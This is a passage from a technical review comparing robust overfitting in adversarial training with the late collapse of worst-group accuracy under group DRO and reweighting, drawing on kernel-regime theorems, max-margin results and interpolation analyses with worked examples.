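An experiment on real images is better evidence. If training avoids memorization, deleting majority images should make a network rely more on the core features, because doing so then leaves fewer exceptions to memorize. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the images with reweighting. Average error was about the same, and larger networks now did better on the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues also found that cutting the groups to equal size gave stable results, with a loss of only 1.5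 points when they removed regularization.

A network that has memorized its minority examples can still have the features it needs to classify new ones. Izmailov and colleagues took the last group DRO checkpoints and replaced only the final layer, fitting the new one on held-out images with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.5% to 88.2% on Waterbirds and from 66.3% to 90.4% on CelebA. Most of the late decline therefore seems to come from how the final layer combines the features. Pretraining probably supplied many of those features, since a ResNet50 that had never trained on Waterbirds also reached 88.2% with a new final layer.

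The same test would be useful for robust overfitting. If training a new final layer on held-out perturbed images restored most of the lost robustness, the two failures would look more alike.

### When larger models do worse

Varying model size also tests the memorization account, because a larger network can memorize more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained ten-layer ResNets of different widths on CelebA with reweighting. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training set and 25.6% on the test set. As width increased, worst-group training error fell to zero, but worst-group test error rose above 60%.

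On Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network's features fixed and trained linear classifiers on varying numbers of random combinations of those features. With 90 combinations, worst-group error was 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. Among classifiers large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

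Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They trained several families of image and language models to convergence with ERM and found that increasing model size never lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pretrained models had higher worst-group accuracy.

The two studies are compatible. In Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, ERM did badly on the worst group at every model size, with errors of more than 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Increasing model size was harmful only with reweighting, where the small models had done well. Without strong regularization, then, a large model can lose the benefit of reweighting, but these results don't show that large models are generally worse on rare groups.

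This narrows the contrast with adversarial training, where wider networks ended with lower robust error. Making a network larger can reduce the benefit of a training method meant to protect the worst group, though it does not always lower that group's accuracy.

### How far the collapse extends today

Pretraining does not prevent the collapse, since Sagawa and colleagues' original networks were pretrained. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline with ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network, and with BERT. They balanced the classes rather than the groups, either by showing examples of the rarer class more often or by giving them more weight. With both methods, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments rose at first, then fell until it was no better than without balancing.

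LaBonte and colleagues trained until the loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. They suspect that the networks overfit the rare group within the rarer class because each of its examples appears so often or has so much weight. If so, the weights may speed up the memorization that later hurts the worst group, in addition to losing their effect. Larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes.

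Some methods avoid a complete fit by training only the final layer of a pretrained network. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied how much weight the rarer class then needs. Let $\pi_+$ be the share of the rarer class, $\pi_-$ the share of the other, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of training examples. For two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss, the weight that equalizes their errors is

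$$\rho \;=\; \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4, the ratio of the class sizes. With one feature for every five examples ($\delta = 0.2$), the formula gives 7. The required weight grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0.4, and above that no weight can equalize the errors. In this model, weighting becomes less effective well before there are as many features as examples. In experiments by Stromberg and colleagues on CelebA, smaller training sets also needed larger weights.

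Group-robust methods still help in this setting. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) tests ERM and robust methods on Waterbirds and CelebA with four frozen pretrained networks. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% for ERM, and the robust methods' averages ranged from 63% to 95%. These figures may be somewhat too favourable, because the analysis leaves out 33 of 200 runs with very low worst-group accuracy.

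Other recent studies also report gains from group DRO, but with measures that could hide a collapse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that accuracy averaged over the groups improved noticeably on most of its datasets, but this average can rise even if the worst group does not improve. On one artificial image task, accuracy on minority examples rose from nearly zero to about 50% after group DRO, while accuracy on the majority groups fell.

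The largest model in these studies is the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that standard group DRO gave it lower losses on held-out data than ordinary fine-tuning did, and suggests that group-robust training can help once a model is large enough. The reweighted ResNets on CelebA showed the opposite. But lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy, and fine-tuning often stops before a language model has fitted all its examples. No published experiment seems to have trained a model of this size with group DRO until it fit every example while tracking its worst-group accuracy.

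## Does the worst-case objective stop mattering once the data are fitted?

For group DRO, the worst-case objective does stop mattering once the data are fitted, at least in models simple enough to analyse. Group DRO and ERM lead a linear model or a very wide network to the same solution, provided both fit all the training data. A similar theorem exists for adversarial training, but it assumes an attack that weakens as the network fits its data. The usual attacks keep a fixed budget, and adversarial training can then reach a different solution from standard training, so the theorem does not show that the two failures share a mechanism.

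### Which solutions have zero loss

Losses are never negative, so the average loss is zero exactly when the worst group's loss is zero. ERM and group DRO therefore have the same minimizers whenever the model can fit all the data, and they differ only in how they rank models that do not fit all the data.

Adversarial training is stricter because it also requires zero loss on every permitted perturbation. A larger perturbation budget leaves fewer solutions, and there may be none. If two images with different labels are so close that an attacker can turn both into the same picture, no network can give that picture both labels.

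However, group DRO and ERM could still give different results despite having the same minimizers. A large model has many minimizers, and group DRO could have an implicit bias towards better ones than ERM finds.

### Different weights, same solution

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study every method that trains on a weighted sum of example losses,

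$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where the weights $q_i^{(t)}$ sum to 1 and may change at every step $t$. They call this class generalized reweighting. It includes ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO.

Their argument is easiest to follow for linear regression with more features than examples. The model predicts $\theta \cdot x$, the loss is half the squared error, and each step with learning rate $\eta$ is

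$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\right) x_i$$

Every term in the sum is a multiple of a training input, so the total change in $\theta$ stays in the span of the inputs (the set of all their linear combinations), whatever the weights. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one change in this span makes the model fit every example. Any generalized reweighting method whose training error goes to zero must converge to that change.

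Suppose there are two training examples, $x_1 = (1,1,0)$ with label 1 and $x_2 = (1,0,1)$ with label −1. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit both, namely $(s,\, 1-s,\, -1-s)$ for any number $s$. Starting from zero, the first step gives

$$\theta^{(1)} = \eta\,(q_1 - q_2,\; q_1,\; -q_2)$$

With equal weights, this points along $(0, 1, -1)$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it points along $(0.8, 0.9, -0.1)$. At a learning rate of 0.5, the model then predicts 0.35 for the second example, whose label is −1. The weights therefore matter a great deal early in training.

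Every later $\theta$ has the form $a x_1 + b x_2 = (a+b,\, a,\, b)$. Fitting the first example requires $2a + b = 1$, and fitting the second requires $a + 2b = -1$. The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, so training ends at $(0, 1, -1)$ with either pair of weights. At the same learning rate, the larger of the two errors takes 16 steps to fall to about 0.01 with equal weights and 66 steps with unequal ones.

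Deleting an example does change the endpoint. Without $x_2$, every update is a multiple of $x_1$, and training ends at $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. This fits the experiments on real images, where deleting examples had a lasting effect and reweighting them did not.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training error goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each weight settles at a positive value. Zhai (2025) explains in *Contextures* that the weights must stay positive because a weight of zero would amount to deleting the example. Group DRO seems able to meet this condition, since it changes the weights only in response to differences in loss, and those differences disappear as the model fits the data. In a small test on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, group DRO's weights settled, and it converged to the same parameters as ERM and fixed group weights.

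### Wide networks and weak penalties

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. In the kernel regime, however, the network is so wide that each parameter barely moves during training, and the output stays close to

$$f(x;\theta) \;\approx\; f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the initial parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ depends on the image but does not change during training, so it acts as a fixed list of features. The span argument then applies to these features instead of the pixels.

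The hard part of the proof is showing that this approximation holds throughout training, even as the weights on the training examples change. Zhai and colleagues found an error in an earlier proof for ordinary training and fixed it by initializing the last layer's weights to zero. For squared loss, they then show that a network trained with generalized reweighting and one trained with ERM from the same starting point give nearly the same output on any new input, and that the difference goes to zero as the networks get wider.

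A penalty on large parameter changes, similar to weight decay, breaks the exact equivalence. In the two-example problem, add $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the weighted loss. The solutions, rounded to two decimals, are:

| Penalty $\mu$ | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| 0.01 | (0, 0.98, −0.98) | (0.03, 0.96, −0.93) |
| 1 | (0, 0.33, −0.33) | (0.24, 0.36, −0.11) |

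With the weak penalty, the two columns are nearly the same. The strong penalty separates them, but then neither model fits its data, and the one with unequal weights predicts the wrong sign for the second example. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for wide networks in general, if the penalized network's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A penalty can therefore preserve the effect of the weights only if it keeps the network from fitting its data closely.

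### In classification the weights fade slowly

Classifiers usually train with a different loss. With labels of 1 and −1, it is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = y\,\theta\cdot x$ is the example's margin, which is positive when the model is right and large when it is confidently right. This loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the parameters of a linear model that can fit its data grow without limit and only their direction settles. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions on the weights and inputs, the direction is always that of the max-margin classifier:

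$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2 = 1} \; \min_i \; y_i\, \theta\cdot x_i$$

This classifier keeps the closest training example as far from the decision boundary as possible, and its formula contains no weights.

The shape of the loss explains why. At large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and an example with weight $q$ contributes

$$q\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln q)}$$

Group DRO can give a waterbird on land about 86 times its ERM weight, which has the same effect as subtracting $\ln 86$, or about 4.5, from its margin. As the margins grow without limit, this fixed subtraction matters less and less.

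However, the worst-case objective may take a very long time to stop mattering. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) cites a rate for ordinary training at which the error in direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps. Halving the error at that rate means squaring the number of steps. This may be why the effect of the importance weights faded so slowly in Byrd and Lipton's networks.

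A loss that falls more slowly can preserve the effect of the weights. If the loss falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$ as the margin $m$ grows, extra weight acts like dividing the margin by a constant instead of subtracting a constant from it, and this effect does not become negligible at large margins. Zhai compared both losses on the six images of digits, after rescaling each parameter vector to length 1. With the usual loss, the reweighted models were about 0.06 from ERM when training halted because the loss had become too small for the computer to represent. With the more slowly falling loss, the distance exceeded 0.22 and was still growing.

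Zhai and colleagues have no such theorem for wide networks trained with the usual classification loss and no penalty, because the parameters grow without limit and eventually leave the region where the linear approximation holds. Their result for wide classifiers requires a penalty, and shows that a network with low enough training loss agrees with the max-margin classifier on every input that is not too close to the boundary. The theorems therefore don't strictly cover the image classifiers that show group-robust collapse.

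### Adversarial training as a form of reweighting

In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) prove a similar result for adversarial training in the kernel regime with squared loss. They conclude that a network trained this way for long enough becomes the one ordinary training would have produced, and so loses the robustness it gained earlier.

Their attack is not the usual one. Instead of limiting how far an image may move, they let the attack climb the loss for a fixed time $S$, at a rate $\eta_i(t)$ that may vary by image and over training. Write $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ for the network's error on image $i$. With squared loss, the force pushing the image is proportional to this error, so an image that the network fits perfectly does not move at all. In the linearized model, the attack multiplies the error by a factor:

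$$e_i \;\longrightarrow\; m_i(t)\, e_i, \qquad m_i(t) = \exp\!\big(k_i\, \eta_i(t)\, S\big)$$

The constant $k_i$ measures how sensitive the untrained network's output is to changes in image $i$. Let $K$ be the matrix whose entries are the dot products between the training images' gradient features, and $M(t)$ the diagonal matrix of the factors $m_i(t)$. The errors on unperturbed images then evolve as

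$$\frac{de}{dt} = -K\,M(t)\,e$$

In ordinary training, $M(t)$ is the identity matrix.

Neither paper proves the link to group DRO, which is an inference from their two sets of equations. For generalized reweighting in a linearized network, the errors follow the same equation, with the example weights in place of the factors $m_i(t)$. In this model, the adversary only reweights the examples. If it triples the error on one image and multiplies the error on another by 1.5, the first image counts twice as much as the second. Unlike the weights, the factors do not sum to 1, but rescaling them all together only changes the speed of training.

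This only seems to contradict the earlier point that reweighting cannot create new inputs, because the linearized model updates its parameters with the features of the original image. The attack changes the size of the error, but the altered image contributes no features of its own, so the updates stay in the same span as in ordinary training.

Fu and Wang do not use the span argument. They solve the equation directly, and one step of their solution combines the effects of many short periods of training into a single matrix exponential. In general, this is exact only if the factors keep the same ratios to one another throughout. The endpoint does not depend on that step, however. Because every $m_i(t)$ is at least 1 and $K$ is positive definite,

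$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\top} K^{-1} e\right) = -2\sum_i m_i(t)\, e_i^2 \;\le\; -2\sum_i e_i^2$$

The quantity in brackets and the errors therefore both fall to zero. Since the updates stay in the span, training ends at the ordinary solution even if the ratios change. As long as Fu and Wang's linearized equation holds, this argument also covers strong attacks that make the factors very unequal, a case they expect to be an exception.

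Returning to the ordinary solution is harmful only if that solution is fragile. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) study ordinary training in the kernel regime on regression problems with noisy labels. They prove that a network stopped at the right time achieves the best possible rate of adversarial risk, but one that interpolates its data is vulnerable to attack. If adversarial training did lead back to that interpolating solution, the network's robustness would have to fall late in training.

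### The networks do not degenerate completely

Fu and Wang tested their theory on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained networks of ordinary width with the standard fixed-budget attack for 20,000 steps (about 213 epochs) and compared them with two infinitely wide networks, whose outputs they could calculate directly. One was the solution of ordinary training. For the other, called Adv-NTK, they used attacked held-out images to choose how long each training example should influence the network. The table shows robust test accuracy in per cent for some of the networks.

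| Network | Budget | Adversarial training, final | Ordinary, infinite width | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 4/255 | 30.6 | 9.9 | 27.4 |
| 3 fully connected layers | 8/255 | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| 5 fully connected layers | 4/255 | 28.7 | 16.2 | 29.0 |
| 5 fully connected layers | 8/255 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| 5 convolutional layers | 4/255 | 20.1 | 8.0 | 30.5 |
| 5 convolutional layers | 8/255 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 |

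Adv-NTK beats the ordinary solution by a wide margin in every row, which suggests that the factors in the theory do provide useful robustness. In most of the CIFAR-10 runs that Fu and Wang plotted, robust test accuracy also rose quickly and then slowly declined, as the theory predicts.

The final networks are harder to reconcile with the theory. Those trained adversarially were much more robust than the ordinary solution, by 12 to 24 percentage points with fully connected layers. They may not have trained for long enough, and the comparison also mixes finite and infinite widths. The convolutional network at 8/255 is weak evidence that robustness survives, because a network that gives every image the same label would score 10%.

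Results from larger networks support the same conclusion. At the end of training, Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network still classified almost half of the test images correctly under attack, so it remained very different from an ordinarily trained network. A more direct test would compare the predictions of adversarially and ordinarily trained networks as training continues, as Byrd and Lipton did for networks trained with different class weights. If the degeneration theory were right, the two kinds of network should agree more and more on attacked images.

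Adv-NTK never beat the best checkpoint of adversarial training in the plotted CIFAR-10 runs. Fu and Wang suggest that finite-width networks gain extra robustness from their nonlinearity, which a theory of linearized networks leaves out.

### A fixed budget changes the endpoint

Standard adversarial training lets the attack move an image by the full budget, no matter how small the network's error on it is. Suppose the network fits an image exactly, but its output changes with slope $s$ as the image moves in the worst direction. An attack of length $\epsilon$ then produces an error of about $\epsilon s$, so the adversarial loss is still positive. Training can reduce this loss by making the network flatter around the image, so it doesn't naturally stop at the ordinary solution unless that solution is already flat there. A second reason Fu and Wang's linearized model doesn't capture this is that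 it fixes each image's slope at its value in the untrained network.

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, analyse a model that can change its slopes. They use kernel regression, the kind of linear model that wide networks resemble, with a fixed attack budget $\epsilon$ and a penalty $\lambda$ on complicated functions. In the limit, the model interpolates the training data whether $\lambda$ is much larger or much smaller than $\epsilon^2$, but it learns a different function in each case. If $\lambda$ is much larger, though still small, the result is close to ordinary kernel regression. If it is much smaller, the model becomes nearly flat at each training point.

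A model that is flat at two training points with different labels has to be steeper somewhere between them. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 at two points one unit apart. A straight line between them has slope 1 everywhere, while a curve that is flat at both ends, such as $3t^2 - 2t^3$, reaches a slope of 1.5 in the middle. A new input that falls there is easier to attack than it would be under the straight line. Zhang and Li prove a version of this for two nearby points and a linear target. With too little penalty, adversarial training gives a mean squared error and a steepest slope that are both more than a tenth higher than for ordinary regression. With a penalty of about $\epsilon^2$, it does better than ordinary regression on both.

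This is also a theory of robust overfitting, but one in which the adversarial objective keeps affecting the solution and the model overfits by satisfying it too exactly at the training points. Group DRO has no counterpart to this mechanism, because its objective does not require the model to be flat anywhere.

The evidence for this theory is limited. The proofs apply to very small budgets. Zhang and Li ran tests on handwritten digits, using random noise instead of an attack. Even the weakest penalty gave a lower error than ordinary regression, for example 0.16 against 0.21 for telling 2s from 7s, which contradicts the predicted ranking. They suspect numerical problems are the cause. In simulations with an adversary, error and steepest slope did behave as predicted.

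Classification gives a cleaner contrast. Li and colleagues study linear classifiers whose data remain separable under attack, so that the loss can approach zero. They prove that adversarial training with a fixed budget $c$ converges in direction to the solution of

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2 = 1} \; \min_i \; \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_q \le c} \; y_i\, \theta\cdot(x_i + \delta_i)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_q$ is the norm that limits the attack. This is a robust max-margin classifier, which maximizes the margin after the attacker has done its worst.

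Suppose the training data are the point $(2,1)$ with label 1 and its mirror image $(-2,-1)$ with label −1. Ordinary training converges to the direction $(2,1)$. Putting different positive weights on the two points doesn't change this, because training starts from zero and every update is a multiple of $(2,1)$.

If the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.5, it moves the first point to $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the second to $(-1.5, -0.5)$ against a classifier with positive parameters. Updates on these points are multiples of $(1.5, 0.5)$, so training converges to the direction $(3,1)$ instead of $(2,1)$. The attack changes the result of training even though both classifiers fit the original data perfectly. The new classifier is also more robust, withstanding any change of less than 1.75 per coordinate, compared with about 1.67 for $(2,1)$. If the attacker could move each coordinate by up to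 1, training would ignore the second coordinate and converge to $(1,0)$, which withstands any change of less than 2.

The result depends on which norm limits the perturbation. If it is the Euclidean norm, the attack subtracts the same amount from the margin of every classifier with $\lVert\theta\rVert_2 = 1$, so it does not change which one has the largest margin. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training in this case converges to the same direction as ordinary training.

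Here, however, ending at the same solution as ordinary training does no harm, because the ordinary max-margin classifier is already the linear classifier that best protects the training data against Euclidean attacks. Adversarial training changes the speed. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach a large margin, whereas adversarial training needs only polynomially many. Ending at the ordinary solution is therefore neither necessary for robust overfitting nor enough to cause it.

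The objective still matters, but in a different way, when the perturbation budget is so large that no linear classifier can fit all the perturbed points. The argument about shared zero-loss solutions then does not apply. Li and colleagues show that the loss has a single finite minimizer, which is also the minimizer of ordinary training with a suitable penalty.

### How far the kernel theory applies

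The theorems about wide networks assume that features stay fixed during training, whereas real networks learn features. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that results from this regime may not transfer, but reply that it has still given considerable insight into networks that are otherwise hard to analyse. There is some reason to think it is informative about group-robust collapse, because replacing only the final layer of a group DRO network recovered most of its lost worst-group accuracy. Much of the decline therefore seems to arise in that layer, which is linear in its features.

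Their other main assumption is that training continues for as long as necessary. They reply that reweighting methods often fail to beat ERM on real applications even with early stopping. This reply is less convincing for Waterbirds and CelebA, where the best group DRO checkpoints were far ahead of ERM. The theory describes the limit that training approaches, but some final checkpoints still keep an advantage, which shows that 50 or 300 epochs may not be enough to reach it.

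The theory also doesn't establish whether the shared endpoint is a good one, so it can't by itself explain the decline in worst-group accuracy. One possible explanation is a bias toward solutions that memorize few examples.

Fu and Wang's proof differs from practical adversarial training in more basic ways than the width of the network. They assume that the number of values in each input grows without limit along with the layers, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. More importantly, they replace the fixed budget with an attack that disappears when the error does. That substitution turns the adversary into a reweighting scheme, but the example of $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$ shows that a fixed budget can have a lasting effect that no reweighting could produce.

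## Can exact fitting harm worst-case accuracy when labels are clean?

Exact fitting can harm worst-case performance even when every label is correct, though noisy labels can make the harm far larger. If label noise were the only cause, it could explain both robust overfitting and group-robust collapse, and cleaning the labels should prevent both.

### What noisy labels add

The usual explanation is that a network that fits a mislabelled training image must give the wrong answer on that image. This hardly affects average accuracy, because few new images match it exactly, but an attacker can alter nearby images to match it.

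Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* Suppose the data lie in equally likely clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing a single class, and a small share of the training labels are wrong at random. With enough examples, every cluster will contain a mislabelled one. An attacker who can move inputs by up to $2\rho$ can then make any classifier that fits the training data exactly, whatever its architecture, misclassify every input. For 100 clusters and 1% wrong labels, their formula shows that about 76,000 examples are enough for this to happen with at least 95% probability.

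*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that naturally occurring label noise harms robustness less than uniform noise does, so results based on uniformly random label errors may overstate the harm.

It is also unclear how much label noise adversarial training fits. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that it ignores noisy labels, but their own results conflict with this. They gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network misclassified only 994 of these 9,000 images, along with 3 others, so it must have fitted most of the random labels.

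In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study a linear regression setting in which a model fits noisy data exactly. As the dataset grows, its ordinary test error goes to zero, but its error under attack grows without limit. They also point out that without noise, the fitted parameter vector is a projection of the true one, so it can't be longer than the true vector. This limits how much an attack can change the model's predictions.

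Neither result excludes the possibility that some cleverer way of fitting noisy regression data would be robust. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, exclude it. Each of their $n$ labels is the value of a smooth function plus noise $\xi_i$, the inputs $X_i$ have $d$ coordinates, and $\beta$ measures how smooth the function is. The attacker can move an input by up to $r$. Up to constant factors, the lowest worst-case risk that any exactly interpolating method can guarantee is

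$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\lVert X_i-x\rVert\le r} \xi_i^2 \; dx$$

The first two terms apply to every method. The third is the error that interpolation adds. It is the largest squared noise among the training points that the attacker can reach from $x$, averaged over inputs $x$.

More data can therefore make an interpolating method less robust. In one simulation with inputs between −2 and 2 and $r = 0.1$, an attacker could typically reach about 4 training points when there were 80 in total, and about 15 when there were 300. With this increase in data, the risk of an interpolating method rose from 1.23 to 2.25, while the risk of a similar non-interpolating method fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

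Peng and Yang also trained a neural network, in the ordinary way, to predict cars' fuel economy from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its median test error rose by 14%, but its error under attack more than doubled. Weight and horsepower don't fully determine fuel economy, so the remaining variation acts as noise even if every recorded value is correct.

With clean labels, every $\xi_i$ is zero and the third term disappears. The theorem then gives interpolating methods the same rate as other methods. But a rate ignores constant factors, so interpolation could still be worse by some fixed proportion.

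### A regression problem with no noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, prove that it can be worse. In their linear regression model, each input has $d$ independent, normally distributed coordinates, and its label is exactly $\theta^\star\cdot x$, where $\theta^\star$ is a true parameter vector of length 1. With more dimensions than examples, many vectors fit the data. They compare the shortest of these, the minimum-norm interpolator, with ridge regression, which minimizes

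$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\theta\cdot x_i\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

A positive penalty $\lambda$ stops ridge regression from fitting the labels exactly. Neither the penalized fit nor the exact fit is trained on attacked inputs. At test time, the attacker may add to the input any perturbation of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$ that is perpendicular to $\theta^\star$, so the correct label stays the same.

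The error of an estimate $\hat\theta$ has two parts. Write $a$ for the parallel error, the squared distance between $\theta^\star$ and the component of $\hat\theta$ along it. Write $b$ for the orthogonal error, the squared length of the rest of $\hat\theta$. The standard risk, or expected squared error without an attack, is $a+b$. The robust risk is

$$a+(1+\epsilon^2)\,b+\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}\,b\,(a+b)}$$

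The standard risk counts the two errors equally, while the attack puts extra weight on the orthogonal one.

One training example in two dimensions shows the trade-off. Let $\theta^\star=(1,0)$, and let the example be $x=(1,1)$ with label 1. The minimum-norm interpolator is $(0.5,0.5)$, which gives too little weight to the first coordinate and too much to the second, which has no effect on the label. The squared error in each weight is 0.25. An attacker who moves the second coordinate by 0.4 changes the prediction by 0.2, although the correct answer stays the same.

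Shrinking the estimate to $(0.4,0.4)$ makes it predict 0.8 for the training example instead of 1. The parallel error rises to 0.36 and the orthogonal error falls to 0.16. The standard risk rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but the robust risk at $\epsilon=0.4$ falls from 0.766 to 0.730.

For large problems, Donhauser and colleagues derive the limits of both errors as $d$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio. Their formulas give these values, again with a budget of 0.4:

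| Dimensions per example | Penalty $\lambda$ | Parallel error | Orthogonal error | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (interpolator) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.360 | 0.169 | 0.529 | 0.748 |
| 4 | 0 (interpolator) | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.766 | 0.051 | 0.817 | 0.955 |

In both cases, regularization worsens average performance but improves worst-case performance. With four dimensions per example, the interpolator is less robust than a model that always predicts zero, which has a robust risk of 1.

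In this model, some regularization helps at any positive budget, because a small penalty lowers the orthogonal error in proportion to $\lambda$ but raises the standard risk only in proportion to $\lambda^2$.

But the improvement is modest. With two dimensions per example, a penalty of 0.3 lowers the robust risk by about 2%, and no choice of penalty lowers it by more than 3%. Hao and Zhang call the adversarial effect in this work "mild". The two papers are consistent, because the noiseless interpolator can have bounded fragility without being the most robust estimate available.

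### Does the harm survive adversarial training?

Because the regression estimates never see an attack in training, the theorem about them is not yet a theorem about robust overfitting. Donhauser and colleagues avoid adversarial training here because, with the usual Euclidean attack, its loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(|y_i-\theta\cdot x_i|+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\right)^2$$

This can't reach zero on their data. They say that it prevents interpolation and acts much like a ridge penalty.

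That is only partly right, because a model can fit the original labels exactly without reaching zero adversarial loss. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator whenever the budget is below a threshold set by the data. In the one-example problem above, the threshold is $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), so adversarial training with a budget of 0.4 ends at $(0.5,0.5)$, although shrinking this estimate would make it more robust.

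*Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) gives some support to the comparison with ridge regression. When adversarial training of a linear regression model converges in the paper's setting, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression problem whose penalty the training process determines. But each training step uses a fresh example, so the model has no fixed training set to overfit.

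In classification, which is closer to practice, Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on data whose label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. With 1,000 examples, 8,000 dimensions and an attack budget of 0.1, the classifier could fit every perturbed training example once the ridge penalty was small enough. Reducing the penalty well below that level substantially increased both standard and robust error. Stopping gradient descent early avoided much of this harm.

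Ordinary attacks could have introduced label noise, because with a budget of 0.1 they can push about 8% of these examples across the true boundary without changing their labels. The overfitting remained when perturbations could not cross the boundary, and robust error was similar.

Their theorem for this case gives the limiting errors as the solution of an optimization problem. They solve it numerically and confirm that regularization helps, but the solutions don't show why. They conjecture that the reason is sparsity, meaning that most of the classifier's weight is on a few coordinates.

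An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every coordinate at once, which makes many small weights more dangerous than one large weight of the same length. Suppose a classifier of length 1 has a weight of 0.9 on the relevant coordinate. If the rest of its length is in one other coordinate, an attack of 0.1 there shifts the output by about 0.04. If the rest is spread evenly over the remaining 7,999 coordinates, an attack of 0.1 on each can shift the output by about 3.9, far more than its typical size of about 1.

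In simulations, a strong penalty produced a sparse classifier with a large average margin. With no penalty, training approached the robust max-margin solution, which spreads its weight more widely because it has to raise the margin of every example.

A further experiment strengthens the case that exact fitting can do harm without label noise. Flipping a moderate share of the training labels made the unpenalized classifier more robust, because it could no longer fit all the data. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better at every noise level, so flipping labels is a poor remedy. Regularization gave almost no benefit when training and testing both used Euclidean attacks, which suggests that the harm depends on the kind of attack.

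Donhauser and colleagues also looked for the effect in neural networks, using only the 1s and 3s from MNIST. They trained networks of three widths and discarded every image that any of these networks took more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. Robust test accuracy was still clearly higher at the best early checkpoint than at the end of training.

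This makes mislabelled images an unlikely explanation, though the filter also removed hard images with correct labels. The experiment seems to have used ordinary training and attacked only the test images, so it is better evidence about interpolation than about adversarial training. It also used only two digit classes and a shallow network, a very different setting from the CIFAR-10 runs of Rice and colleagues.

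### From attacks to groups

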